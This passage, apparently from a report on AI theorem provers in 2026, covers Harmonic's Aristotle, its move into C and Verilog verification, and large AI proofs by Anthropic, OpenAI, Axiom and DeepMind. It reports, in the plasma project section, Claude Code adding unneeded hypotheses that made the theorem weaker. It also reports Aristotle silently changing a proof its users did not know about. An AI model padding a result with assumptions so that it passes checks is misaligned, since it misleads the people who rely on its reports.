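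- On problem 21.24, they told the team that a mathematician named Rundström had solved it independently. Rundström's note is dated 30 January, two months before Aristotle's.
- On problem 21.147, they already knew Aristotle's example, which was a commutative group, and had meant to ask about noncommutative ones. Aristotle then placed its example inside a larger noncommutative group, which answered the intended question.
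- On problem 21.149, one of them agreed that Aristotle's solution was correct but explained that the intended question was harder. That question is still open, so the problem is not among the eight. The Notebook now has a more precise wording.

The last case resembles Erdős problem 124, but this time the authors consulted the person who had asked the question before announcing a solution.

### One attempt at the grasshopper problem

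In Lau's experiment with the grasshopper problem, by contrast, nobody intervened. Aristotle did not prove the main theorem, so there is no finished proof to compare in length with a human one.

Induction on the number of jumps, the obvious way to find an order that avoids every forbidden point, fails because removing a jump need not remove a forbidden point. For example, with jumps of 1, 2 and 3 and forbidden points at 1 and 3, saving the jump of 1 for last leaves two jumps with both forbidden points still in their path. The induction covers only one forbidden point for two jumps.

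The Kourovka team would probably have turned the missing counting step into its own lemma and submitted it again. A single failed run does not rule out that Aristotle could have finished with that kind of help.

### Building on a proof by Claude

Aristotle also improved a result that a general-purpose model had proved. In 1975 Choi, Erdős and Szemerédi showed that, for some fixed C, any n + C of the numbers from 1 to 2n include all six pairwise sums of some four different positive integers. In *The cardinality of a set containing the pairwise sums*, van Doorn and Erlbacher (2026) prove that C = 4 is enough for every n ≥ 6, and that C = 3 is not.

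The odd numbers alone are never enough, because at least two of the six sums are even. Adding 2, 2n − 2 and 2n gives a set of n + 3 numbers that still fails. With n = 6, the set is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 together with 2, 10 and 12.

People and two AI systems took turns getting C down to 4:

1. Van Doorn sketched a proof for C = 3166, and Aristotle lowered this to 2270.
2. Claude built on Aristotle's Lean file and proved that C = 4 is enough when n is at least 331,777.
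3. The authors asked Aristotle to clean up Claude's file and improve it if possible, with no further hints. It simplified the proof and brought the threshold down to 62.
4. A computer checked the remaining small values.

The authors then worked through the proof and wrote their own version, which starts at n = 3000 because they simplified some steps for readers and left more cases to the computer. Aristotle worked without guidance at the third stage, but it had a complete proof to start from, so this is a better example of its ability to work with a given argument than of its ability to find one from scratch.

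Two shorter papers combine discovery with other tasks. *Gaps in Multiplicative Sidon Sets* (2026) is about sets of whole numbers whose pairwise products are all different. Aristotle proved one theorem, and people then proved a stronger one. Aristotle also formalized the stronger theorem, but it assumed two published results that the proof uses, so the Lean proof guarantees the theorem only if those results are correct.

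In *Global Product Intersection Sets in Semigroups* (2026), Aristotle solved two problems from a published list. When its users asked whether it could resolve others on the list, it found that two more followed from what it had already proved. This is the closest Aristotle came to choosing what to prove, although people had chosen the list and asked it to look for more. The prompt did not define "asymptotically strictly decreasing", and Aristotle used a stricter definition than the list's. The Lean file includes a proof that both definitions give the same answer.

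Monticone is an author of four of the five papers in which Aristotle found new proofs, and van Doorn of at least three. Both know the system well, and one works for Harmonic. Lean checks their proofs the same way it checks anyone else's, but a newcomer is unlikely to get the same results from the first prompt.

### A repair that nobody noticed

Aristotle can repair a proof while formalizing it. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), it produced a Lean proof from a draft by ChatGPT. The draft relied on a map that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs, but sometimes sent two inputs to the same output. The authors noticed this error after Aristotle had finished the Lean proof.

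This puzzled them, because Lean had accepted the proof. They translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics and found that Aristotle had replaced the map with one that worked. Their paper now uses Aristotle's version. The repair is like the one in Olympiad problem 4, but here the users learned of it only by accident. A successful formalization shows that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof is sound.

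Aristotle formalized the four main statements of *A counterexample to a conjecture of Sárközy on sums and products* (2026) and helped prepare the manuscript.

When software writes the formal statements, Aristotle may be more useful for finding bad ones. *Euclean* (2026) describes a test on 100 geometry problems that software had translated into Lean. Aristotle proved 25 and left 19 unresolved. The other 56 were false or trivial as stated. Some of the 25 it proved were also easier than the original problems. For example, one problem requires students to compute a length, but its Lean statement already contains the answer, √2.

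### Ilin's plasma theorem

Vasily Ilin, a mathematician at the University of Washington, used Aristotle as one of several tools in the work described in *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium*. That work ended on 10 March, a week before the launch, so it is evidence about the earlier prover.

The theorem is about a plasma, a gas of charged particles, that has stopped changing. Under suitable conditions, its particle velocities follow the same bell curve everywhere, its electric field is zero, and its magnetic field is constant. Gemini wrote the proof in ordinary language, and Ilin checked it by hand. Claude Code managed the Lean project and sent difficult lemmas to Aristotle.

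Of the 220 submissions, Aristotle proved 111, disproved 28 and returned 66 with gaps, and the other 15 failed. The successful proofs took a median of nine minutes. In *Clawristotle*, the project's online repository, Ilin credits Claude Code with 99% of the Lean code. This is hard to reconcile with 111 proofs from Aristotle, unless they were very short or Claude Code rewrote them. Counting lines would understate Aristotle's contribution in any case, since a disproof may add no code.

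Claude Code's worst fault was assuming things it should have proved. By 4 March it had added so many assumptions that the main theorem had 42 hypotheses. Lean accepts such a theorem, but each unnecessary hypothesis weakens it, and in the extreme case one could assume the conclusion itself. Ilin repeatedly told Claude Code to leave a `sorry` instead, and the final version has 12 hypotheses.

An error remained even after ten days of this. When Ilin announced the result on the Lean forum, the Mathlib maintainer Sébastien Gouëzel checked only one line and found that a hypothesis there required functions to be analytic (equal to their power series near each point). Ilin had meant smooth, which is a weaker condition, so fixing the error made the theorem stronger. Gouëzel also suggested proving that at least one plasma satisfies all the hypotheses, because if none did, the theorem would be true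 but apply to nothing.

Ilin spent about 50 hours supervising and $200 on a Claude subscription. At Anthropic's usual prices for developers, the same usage would have cost about $6,300.

### Grothendieck vanishing and the cost of bad definitions

Ilin next set out to formalize Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a known result in geometry. The theorem concerns cohomology groups, which are numbered from 0 upwards and measure obstacles to fitting local information on a space into a global whole. Under the theorem, every group numbered above the dimension of the space is zero, for a broad class of spaces. On a curve, for instance, only groups 0 and 1 can be nonzero.

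For *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) wrote the Lean statement by hand and gave Claude Code the proof from Hartshorne's textbook. Claude Code again did most of the work, and Aristotle proved lemmas of limited scope. The complete proof was about 5,000 lines long and took nine active days.

Brian Nugent, the Lean expert of the two, then spent a week reviewing it as if it were going into a library. Claude Code had made 62 definitions of its own, and Nugent judged 61 of them poor. One just gave a new name to the statement that n is less than the dimension of the space, which stops Lean's automatic tactics from recognizing it as an inequality. Another defined a concept for one kind of object when it makes sense for many, so a later user would have to define it again and connect the two versions.

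Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex spent two weeks responding to the review. They made nearly every specific change Nugent had requested, including some that affected much of the project. They rarely spotted similar problems that the review had not listed, and the definitions did not noticeably improve. *Clawristotle* (2026) estimates that the model use would have cost about $15,000 at developer prices.

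The human steps in the main cases compare as follows:

| Human step | h-bases | Kourovka | Grasshopper | Plasma | Grothendieck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Nathanson posed it | The team, to suit Aristotle | Lau | Ilin | Ilin and Nugent |
| Stating it formally | Not described | Aristotle, with corrections | Aristotle | Claude Code; Ilin checked it | People, by hand |
| Supplying the idea | Nobody | Nobody, apart from help in isolating hard parts | Lau hinted at methods | Nobody; Gemini found it | Hartshorne's textbook |
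| Intervening | Not described | Repeated prompting | Nobody | About 50 hours of supervision | Instructions, then a long review |
| Judging the result | Nathanson | Editors and problem authors | Lau | Ilin and Gouëzel | Nugent |

### Do projects accept the code unchanged?

These papers offer little support for Harmonic's claim that large projects increasingly accept Aristotle's code unchanged. The Kourovka team, which included a Harmonic employee, did not consider Aristotle's first working files ready for Mathlib. They generalized reusable results, reorganized the code, and improved its speed and documentation, partly by hand and partly with Aristotle.

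They also describe a flaw much like the ones Nugent found. One problem they tried needed the outer automorphism group, a standard concept that Mathlib lacked. Aristotle wrote out what the statement meant in lower-level terms instead of defining the concept. The result was logically correct but much less useful for developing the theory further.

The Grothendieck review is weaker evidence about Aristotle, because Claude Code did most of that project, but it explains why some contributions could go in unchanged while others could not. If a project already has the right statement, other files can cite the theorem without depending on how its proof works, so an ugly proof does limited harm. *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* used Aristotle in this way for a significant part of its proofs. A bad definition, however, affects everything built on it. Harmonic's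 claim is plausible for proofs of fixed lemmas, but nothing in these papers supports it for whole files with new definitions.

### How AI-written proofs differ in structure

In *Studying proof data with proof theory* (October 2026), Aryal tried to measure the untidiness that users complain about by examining the proof terms that Lean's kernel checks, rather than the text of the files. Most of the AI-written material came from OpenAI (96 projects and about 36,000 theorems), but the study also included some of Aristotle's 2025 Olympiad proofs.

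Aryal looked at intermediate claims, which a proof establishes once and can then use several times. Suppose a proof uses the same 10-step argument three times and has 10 other steps. It has 40 steps when written out in full. Stating the argument once as a claim takes 10 steps, plus one to name it and three to cite it, so with the 10 other steps the total falls to 24. If the proof uses the argument only once, naming it raises the total from 20 to 22.

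For each proof, Aryal compared the saving that the author's claims achieve with the saving available from naming every repeated argument worth naming:

| Source | Proofs measured | Share of available saving achieved | Proofs made longer by their claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | about 143,000 | 73% | 13% |
| Human research projects | 3,195 | 61% | 26% |
| OpenAI | about 26,000 | 31% | 40% |
| Aristotle, Olympiad | 29 | 33% | 55% |

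OpenAI's proofs thus contain many claims that don't shorten them, and repeat arguments that could have been stated once. Part of the gap comes from automatic tactics, which produce long, repetitive proof terms. Among proofs without these tactics, the gap is smaller, at 86% for Mathlib and 55% for OpenAI.

Aristotle's figures look similar to OpenAI's, but Aryal considers 29 proofs too few to test. The sample is also skewed toward shorter proofs, because two thirds of the Olympiad theorems no longer compiled in the newer version of Lean, and longer proofs are more likely to break. The proofs date from 2025, so they can't show whether Aristotle Agent writes better code.

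A claim that saves no steps can still help a reader follow an argument, and about three quarters of the intermediate claims in Mathlib are used only once. Aryal's measure therefore captures repetition and wasted steps better than readability. It also doesn't measure whether a lemma is general enough to reuse, and lack of generality was one of the main problems Nugent found by reading the code.

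## October 2026: from mathematics to software and chips

On 27 October 2026 Harmonic extended Aristotle to programs written in C and to chip designs written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Customers pay by usage, according to KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, a Reuters report. EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) reports that Harmonic did not disclose a price. In March Tenev had called the system "free (for now)". Companies that can't send their code to Harmonic can run Aristotle on their own servers.

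Harmonic used to call Aristotle Agent the "world's first autonomous mathematician". It now calls it "The AI agent that proves software correct" and lists software and hardware ahead of mathematics among its uses. Harmonic says it made the change because AI systems write code faster than people can review it, while formal verification has been slow, expensive and limited to specialists.

### Proving a program correct

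A proof about a program covers only one stated requirement, but it covers every possible input, while a test covers only the inputs it runs. Someone must first describe in Lean what the code does. This description is called the model. The requirement, or specification, then becomes a theorem about the model, which the prover must either prove or disprove with a counterexample.

Take a function that should return the larger of two integers:

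```
def larger (a b : ℤ) : ℤ := if a ≤ b then b else a

theorem larger_weak (a b : ℤ) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b := by
  unfold larger
  split_ifs <;> omega
```

The theorem states that the result is at least as large as both inputs. The proof unfolds the definition, splits it into the cases a ≤ b and a > b, and leaves the arithmetic to the tactic `omega`. The theorem is true, but a function that returns |a| + |b| would satisfy it too, and for 3 and 5 that function returns 8. The specification is too weak because it never requires the result to be one of the two inputs. This one does:

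```
theorem larger_right (a b : ℤ) :
    a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := by
  unfold larger
  split_ifs <;> omega
```

Now only one answer is possible for each pair of inputs. If a programmer had swapped the two branches, the theorem would be false, because for the inputs 1 and 2 the function would return 1, which is less than 2.

The model of C can also be wrong, for example if it leaves out the limit on the size of integers. Suppose a C function finds the larger of two numbers, a and b, by checking whether a − b is positive. With Lean's unlimited integers this works, and the second theorem is still provable. But a typical C integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If a is that number and b is −1, then a − b is too large by one, and the C standard doesn't define what the program does next. On many machines the result wraps around to a negative number,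 and the function returns −1 even though a is larger.

The model of a chip describes how the chip's state changes at each clock tick. An engineer can use induction to prove that a property always holds, by showing that it holds when the chip starts and that every tick preserves it.

### How Aristotle handles C and Verilog

A fixed compiler with no AI in it turns the user's code into Lean, according to Harmonic's overview page, *Aristotle*. For C, the compiler uses separation logic, a method for tracking which parts of memory each piece of code may touch. It also translates any assertions in the code. If the user instead describes a requirement in English, Aristotle writes the theorem. It can also read the code and suggest properties to prove.

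AI then proposes the proof one step at a time, and goes back to try something else when Lean rejects a step. This sounds like the search in Harmonic's 2025 paper, and it is the best sign so far that the current product still uses that search, though a few lines on a product page are weak evidence.

Each property comes back in one of three states:

- **Proved**, with a list of the assumptions behind the proof.
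- **Refuted**, with a counterexample that the user can run on the original code.
- **Unresolved**, if Aristotle could not settle it.

Developers can keep the properties alongside their code and have Aristotle check them again after every change.

Harmonic illustrates this with Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014. An attacker could send a short message, claim that it was long, and receive whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. The requirement in Harmonic's example is "The response is never longer than the request." That would have caught Heartbleed, but it is weak in the same way as `larger_weak`, because a server that returned the right number of bytes from the wrong part of its memory would satisfy it.

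Harmonic promises on its page to prove that C code "has no undefined behavior", which would rule out the kind of failure in the subtraction example. EconoTimes is more cautious, saying the feature covers some forms of undefined behaviour along with functional correctness. For Verilog, Harmonic offers proofs of safety properties (something bad never happens), liveness properties (something good eventually happens) and functional properties (the circuit computes the right thing).

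### VERINA: 160 proofs and 23 disproofs

Harmonic had tested Aristotle on software long before the expansion. Shanker (2025) announced the result on the Lean forum on 3 December 2025, in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*. Researchers at UC Berkeley and Meta built VERINA, a benchmark of small programs with specifications. Each of its 189 entries, as Harmonic used them, has a precondition on the inputs, the program itself, a postcondition on the output, and the claim that the output meets the postcondition whenever the inputs meet the precondition.

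Aristotle proved 160 of these claims and disproved 23, for a total of 183 of 189, or 96.8%, so Harmonic's arithmetic is right. Proofs alone come to 84.7%. Counting the disproofs is fair because some of the programs do not meet their specifications, and no prover could show that they do. Excluding the 23 false claims gives nearly the same rate, 160 of 166, or 96.4%.

Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code, Achieving New State-of-the-Art of 96.8%* includes two examples. In one, a program finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list. For the list 3, 1, 2, 5, the answer is 3, because the longest increasing subsequence is 1, 2, 5. The specification takes the slow, obvious approach of listing every subsequence, keeping the increasing ones, and requiring that one of them has the stated length and none is longer. As with `larger`, both requirements are necessary, since an answer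 of 99 would satisfy the second but not the first. A specification can be far too slow to run in practice and still be useful, because its purpose is to be easy to check.

The other program picks the k most frequent numbers in a list. Aristotle disproved the claim with the list 4, 1, 2, 1, 4 and k = 2. Both 4 and 1 occur twice, and the specification requires tied numbers to appear in the order in which they first occur, so 4 must come before 1. The program does not guarantee this. Harmonic first describes the result as a bug in the algorithm and later blames the specification. Both readings are possible, because a disproof shows only that the program and the specification disagree, and a person has to decide which one to change. (This disproof also uses `native_decide`.)

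VERINA's programs and specifications were already in Lean, so the result doesn't show how well Harmonic translates C. Harmonic also compared Aristotle with the language models that VERINA's developers had tested when they created the benchmark, and stronger ones were available by December. AlephProver later scored higher on VERINA and on VeriSoftBench, another software test, according to its developer.

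### LibTomMath and a chip bug 110,000 cycles deep

The programming language Tcl and the remote-login program Dropbear SSH both use LibTomMath, a C library for arithmetic on very large integers. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ научился математически доказывать, что код рабочий. Осталось убедить в этом компьютер*, reports that Aristotle fixed three bugs in the library and made its modular exponentiation 31–38% faster. Several common encryption methods depend on this operation, which finds the remainder when a large power is divided by another number.

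Programmers hesitate to optimize code like this because a shortcut may fail on one input in a trillion. Aristotle proved that the faster version meets the same specification, so on Harmonic's account the shortcut is correct for every input the specification covers. The speed was measured in Harmonic's internal tests, and the proof can't confirm it. If the specification covers only the answer, the proof also doesn't cover how long each calculation takes, which can matter in cryptography because small timing differences can reveal a secret key.

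In Harmonic's second case study, from the chip designer Tensordyne, Aristotle found bugs that appear only after 110,000 clock cycles. A chip running at a billion cycles a second gets that far in about a tenth of a millisecond, but a simulation is far slower and exposes the bugs only if it is given the right sequence of inputs. In a testimonial on Harmonic's page, Jonathan Ko, a verification engineer at Tensordyne, calls Aristotle "nearly fire-and-forget" and says it also flags ambiguities in the company's written specifications.

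Antipov points out that nobody has independently compared these results with those of other tools. Hardware companies have used automatic verification tools for decades, so the interesting comparison would be how many of the same bugs those tools find, and how quickly.

### Four hours at a fusion laboratory

The evidence least dependent on Harmonic comes from the DIII-D National Fusion Facility in San Diego. Researchers at General Atomics describe it in an abstract for a November workshop of the International Atomic Energy Agency. EconoTimes describes two separate pieces of work.

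In one, Aristotle examined Verilog already in use in a diagnostic system that measures the plasma by scattering laser light from it. Aristotle found several rare errors, which the researchers estimate could have taken days to find by hand.

The other exercise got more attention. Starting from a research paper and a 254-word prompt, Aristotle recreated C code for one calculation from the plasma control system. It then wrote a Verilog version to run on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. According to the researchers, it proved on the first attempt that the two versions agree bit for bit, and the whole exercise took four hours.

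Reuters summarized this as rebuilding part of the laboratory's "reactor-control software", which suggests more than a single calculation. The proof shows only that the C and the Verilog are equivalent, so both could contain the same mistake if Aristotle misread a formula in the paper. Mitchell Clark, who was due to present the work, says in Harmonic's testimonial that Aristotle also verified the safety of the C code, but safety in this sense does not mean that the formula is right. To check the formula, an engineer would still have to compare the code with the paper or with the laboratory's existing program.

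In terms of the report's five steps, people at DIII-D chose the task and supplied the idea through the paper. Aristotle wrote the code and the proof, apparently without further help.

### What still has to be trusted

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof checker can't determine whether the model matches the real code or whether the specification matches what people want. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in this point, but their examples are concrete.

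On the first question, they warn against letting a language model write the formal model of the code. When one research team asked Claude to formally model the coordination algorithm in Etcd, a widely used database, it returned essentially the textbook algorithm. That model passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's actual code. Across leading AI systems, formal models like this scored near 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

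Harmonic's answer is its fixed compiler. This is an advantage because a compiler makes the same mistake every time, so one fix corrects it everywhere. But the compiler could still misrepresent C or Verilog. Tolmach and Klaus would ideally want a proof that the translator is correct, or at least a test that compares the results of running the model and the original program on the same inputs. Harmonic does something similar for refuted properties by replaying each counterexample on the user's code. Proved properties have no equivalent check. If the compiler mistakenly gave C unlimited integers, for example, the faulty subtraction function would come back as proved.

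Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that proofs are harder for people to check than bug reports. A person can check a bug report by running the program. A proof covers every input, so a mistake in any definition it relies on can invalidate the whole claim, and few people can review those definitions. Keles is optimistic about the technology and counts Harmonic's work on C and hardware as an early sign of its economic value. But he wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

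The second question is the faithfulness problem from mathematics again. Tolmach and Klaus give an example in which an AI translator received the deliberately false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45) and made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false conclusion becomes provable. A program can have the same defect if its precondition rules out every input.

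Harmonic partly addresses this by listing assumptions, which lets users spot impossible ones, and by putting assertions that programmers write themselves through the compiler without any AI. Requirements written in English still depend on Aristotle's translation, which was a weakness in the mathematical tests. The properties Aristotle suggests also need review, because code shows what a program does but often not what its author wanted. For example, if a shop's program charges tax twice, Aristotle might suggest the property that it always charges tax twice.

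A verified program also depends on software that its proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes random testing of a verified implementation of zlib, a compression format. The tests exposed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. Harmonic's proofs about C programs start from the source code, so they also depend on the ordinary C compiler that turns it into a working program.

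### Anthropic and Theorem's 123 libraries

Five days before Harmonic's expansion, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced a much larger project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof. The proofs are in Rocq, an older language comparable to Lean.

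The project took its specifications from existing tests, so nobody had to translate requirements from English. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes software, feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the software converted these tests into theorems automatically. Each theorem covers all inputs up to a size limit, whereas a test tries many inputs but not all of them.

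Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs along the way, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs are about the compiled machine code, so they don't rely on the C compiler being correct. A typical program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction.

The guarantee is narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs under 64 MB. The programs run in a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, so the proofs hold only if that model is accurate. They don't show that the libraries return correct answers, but in one case Claude went further and proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code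 follows the published standard for the format.

Google DeepMind followed on 10 November with proofs about Signal, the encrypted messaging system. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves properties such as secrecy and authentication for the machine code of Signal's main library.

| | Harmonic | Anthropic and Theorem | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proofs cover | C source code and Verilog | Machine code from 123 libraries | Machine code of Signal's library |
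| Main properties | The user's own, or ones Aristotle suggests | No crashes or memory errors | Secrecy and authentication |
| Source of the specifications | Assertions, English or Aristotle | Existing fuzz tests | An agent guided by people |
| Proof language | Lean | Rocq | Lean |
| Form | Paid service | Research project | Research project with public code |

Harmonic is the only one of the three with a product that a company could buy for its own C code or chip design. Anthropic and DeepMind have published evidence on a much larger scale. DeepMind also reports that people must trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of the processor's behaviour, on which its 6.5 million lines of Lean proof rest. Harmonic's overview page gives no such figure for its compiler.

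## September to November 2026: large proofs by general-purpose models

When Harmonic launched Aristotle Agent in March, the best results by AI systems working without a human proof idea were solutions to a few Erdős problems and a proof of Fel's conjecture. By late November, AI systems had settled two of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and had written Lean proofs of two landmark twentieth-century theorems. General-purpose models produced three of these four results. Axiom Math, which specializes in formal proof, produced the other, a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

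| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Anthropic | Axiom Math | OpenAI | Levent Alpöge, with Claude |
| Task | Formalize a known proof | Formalize a known proof and repair it | Find a new proof and formalize it | Find a new proof and formalize it |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days | 88 hours, then 17 for Lean | Not stated |
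| Agents | Dozens | Dozens | About 10,000 | Not stated |
| Formal statement | Already in Mathlib | Needed about 5,600 lines of definitions | Part of GPT-6 Astra's Lean work | Already in Mathlib |
| Proof idea | Wiles, in a later simplified version | About 100 mathematicians, plus one new theorem | The agents | Alpöge and Claude |
| Intervening | Occasional instructions | Staff directed the agents and consulted experts | Staff moved agents and shared results between groups | Alpöge guided the approach |
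| Checks | Lean and comparator | Lean | Lean | Several independent checkers and two comparison tools |

All four problems were already famous, so nobody needed an AI system to choose them.

### Formalizing two known proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, set dozens of Claude agents to work on it from 7 to 17 August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, which stated the goal. But Peng did set priorities, with messages such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

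The first attempts failed because, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and collaborators at Columbia University had designed. Prove2Me keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which, so agents can see what to prove next. It stores statements separately from proofs, which makes Lean compile faster, and describes each theorem in English so that other agents can find and reuse it. Zhang and colleagues had blamed the same kind of drift for the failure of long runs, so the harness probably mattered as well as the model. The successful run produced 13 million lines of Lean, over five times the size of Mathlib.

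Kevin Buzzard has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days*, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, but a great deal about what formalization can now do.

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, credits 31 people, who gave the agents an initial blueprint. Two of them, Vasily Ilin and Brian Nugent, had used Aristotle and Claude Code together earlier in the year.

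The job involved some new mathematics because the published proof had gaps. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, the most serious involving the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a key claim in a 1986 proof of that theorem is false. Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon to prove a new theorem that closed the gap.

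Axiom announced the formalized classification on 26 October, sooner than most people had expected. On 3 September, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) had described a team from Tsinghua and Warwick universities whose AI system had spent about seven months formalizing four of the theorems that lead up to the classification. One of those four had earlier taken 15 people six years. A member of the team said the full classification was still a very long way off.

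### Solving two open problems

OpenAI's system proved that, under the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a fluid that starts at rest and feels only a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the work went:

1. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones, asking some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to disprove it.
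2. Nearly 100 agents settled an easier question in about 50 hours. It concerned the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.
3. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
4. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra produced and checked the Lean version in another 17 hours.

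According to this account, the agents found the proof idea, but OpenAI's staff acted as a research director would, deciding where to put people and which partial results to share. In *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, Shepherd (2026) calls this "a substantial research process behind a short description of a breakthrough".

The origin of the approach is also disputed. The rumours concerned Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a different version of the Euler problem. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning of the pair's method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Buckmaster has said he does not know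 whether OpenAI used their data, according to Shepherd. Even if OpenAI's account is complete, the rumours helped its staff by suggesting that such problems were within reach. Lean can't settle the dispute because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

Alpöge was more directly involved in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was therefore a collaboration, and it is weaker evidence of autonomy than the size of the achievement might suggest.

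The Riemann proof is the best checked of the four. Cornelißen (2026), in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis*, points out that the formal statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed, so Alpöge could not have worded it to suit his argument. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Sutherland recorded that one independent checker went through that export in under 28 minutes. By comparison, when Andrew Wiles presented his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, reviewers took two months to find a critical gap, and he needed another year to repair it.

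In late November, Anthropic and, a few hours later, OpenAI released Lean-verified proofs that two classes of computational problems, VP and VNP, are different. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, many experts saw this 1979 conjecture as a step towards P versus NP, which remains open.

### What is left for a specialist prover

In January, GPT-5.2 Pro found the argument for Erdős problem 728 and Aristotle formalized it in Lean. By September, OpenAI no longer needed a specialized system for formalization, because GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that it also sells to customers, formalized the Navier–Stokes proof. Cook (2026) observes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that Lean proofs now routinely accompany AI solutions to open conjectures. General-purpose models had also overtaken Aristotle on ProofBench by then.

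People without huge computing budgets can also use these tools. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Anthropic and other companies also offer mathematicians free or discounted access, so Aristotle's free service is a smaller advantage than it was in March.

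One argument for specialists is that more AI proofs need more checking. On 6 October OpenAI released over 700 research papers, and Calegari (2026) says in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* that some of them are wrong. Buzzard counted 290 papers with Lean code, which suggests that hundreds had none. Harmonic made a similar argument for its October move into software. But this supports formal proof more than Harmonic in particular, since a general-purpose model can also write the Lean.

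A specialist might also be cheaper. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, but most of that went to searching for a proof. Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion tokens, or $300,000 at the same price, and most users want something far smaller. Whether Aristotle would do such work for less is unknown.

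Access is a stronger point in Harmonic's favour, at least for the hardest problems, because anyone can submit a problem to Aristotle. Anthropic and OpenAI used internal models for the Fermat and Navier–Stokes proofs, and few mathematicians could pay for 10,000 agents. Harmonic's advantage lasts only until those companies release models of similar strength, which in 2026 has often taken only months.

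Axiom's work suggests that specialists could also build libraries for other people to use. In November it released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page online reference for algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes 16 million lines of code whose definitions and theorems other projects can import. Every item has a tag linking it to the original text. Nugent's review of the Grothendieck project showed that good definitions are hard for AI systems to write, so a company with mathematicians on staff may have an advantage in this work. Harmonic could compete for it, but Aristotle has shown the same weakness with definitions.

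### Proofs that nobody understands yet

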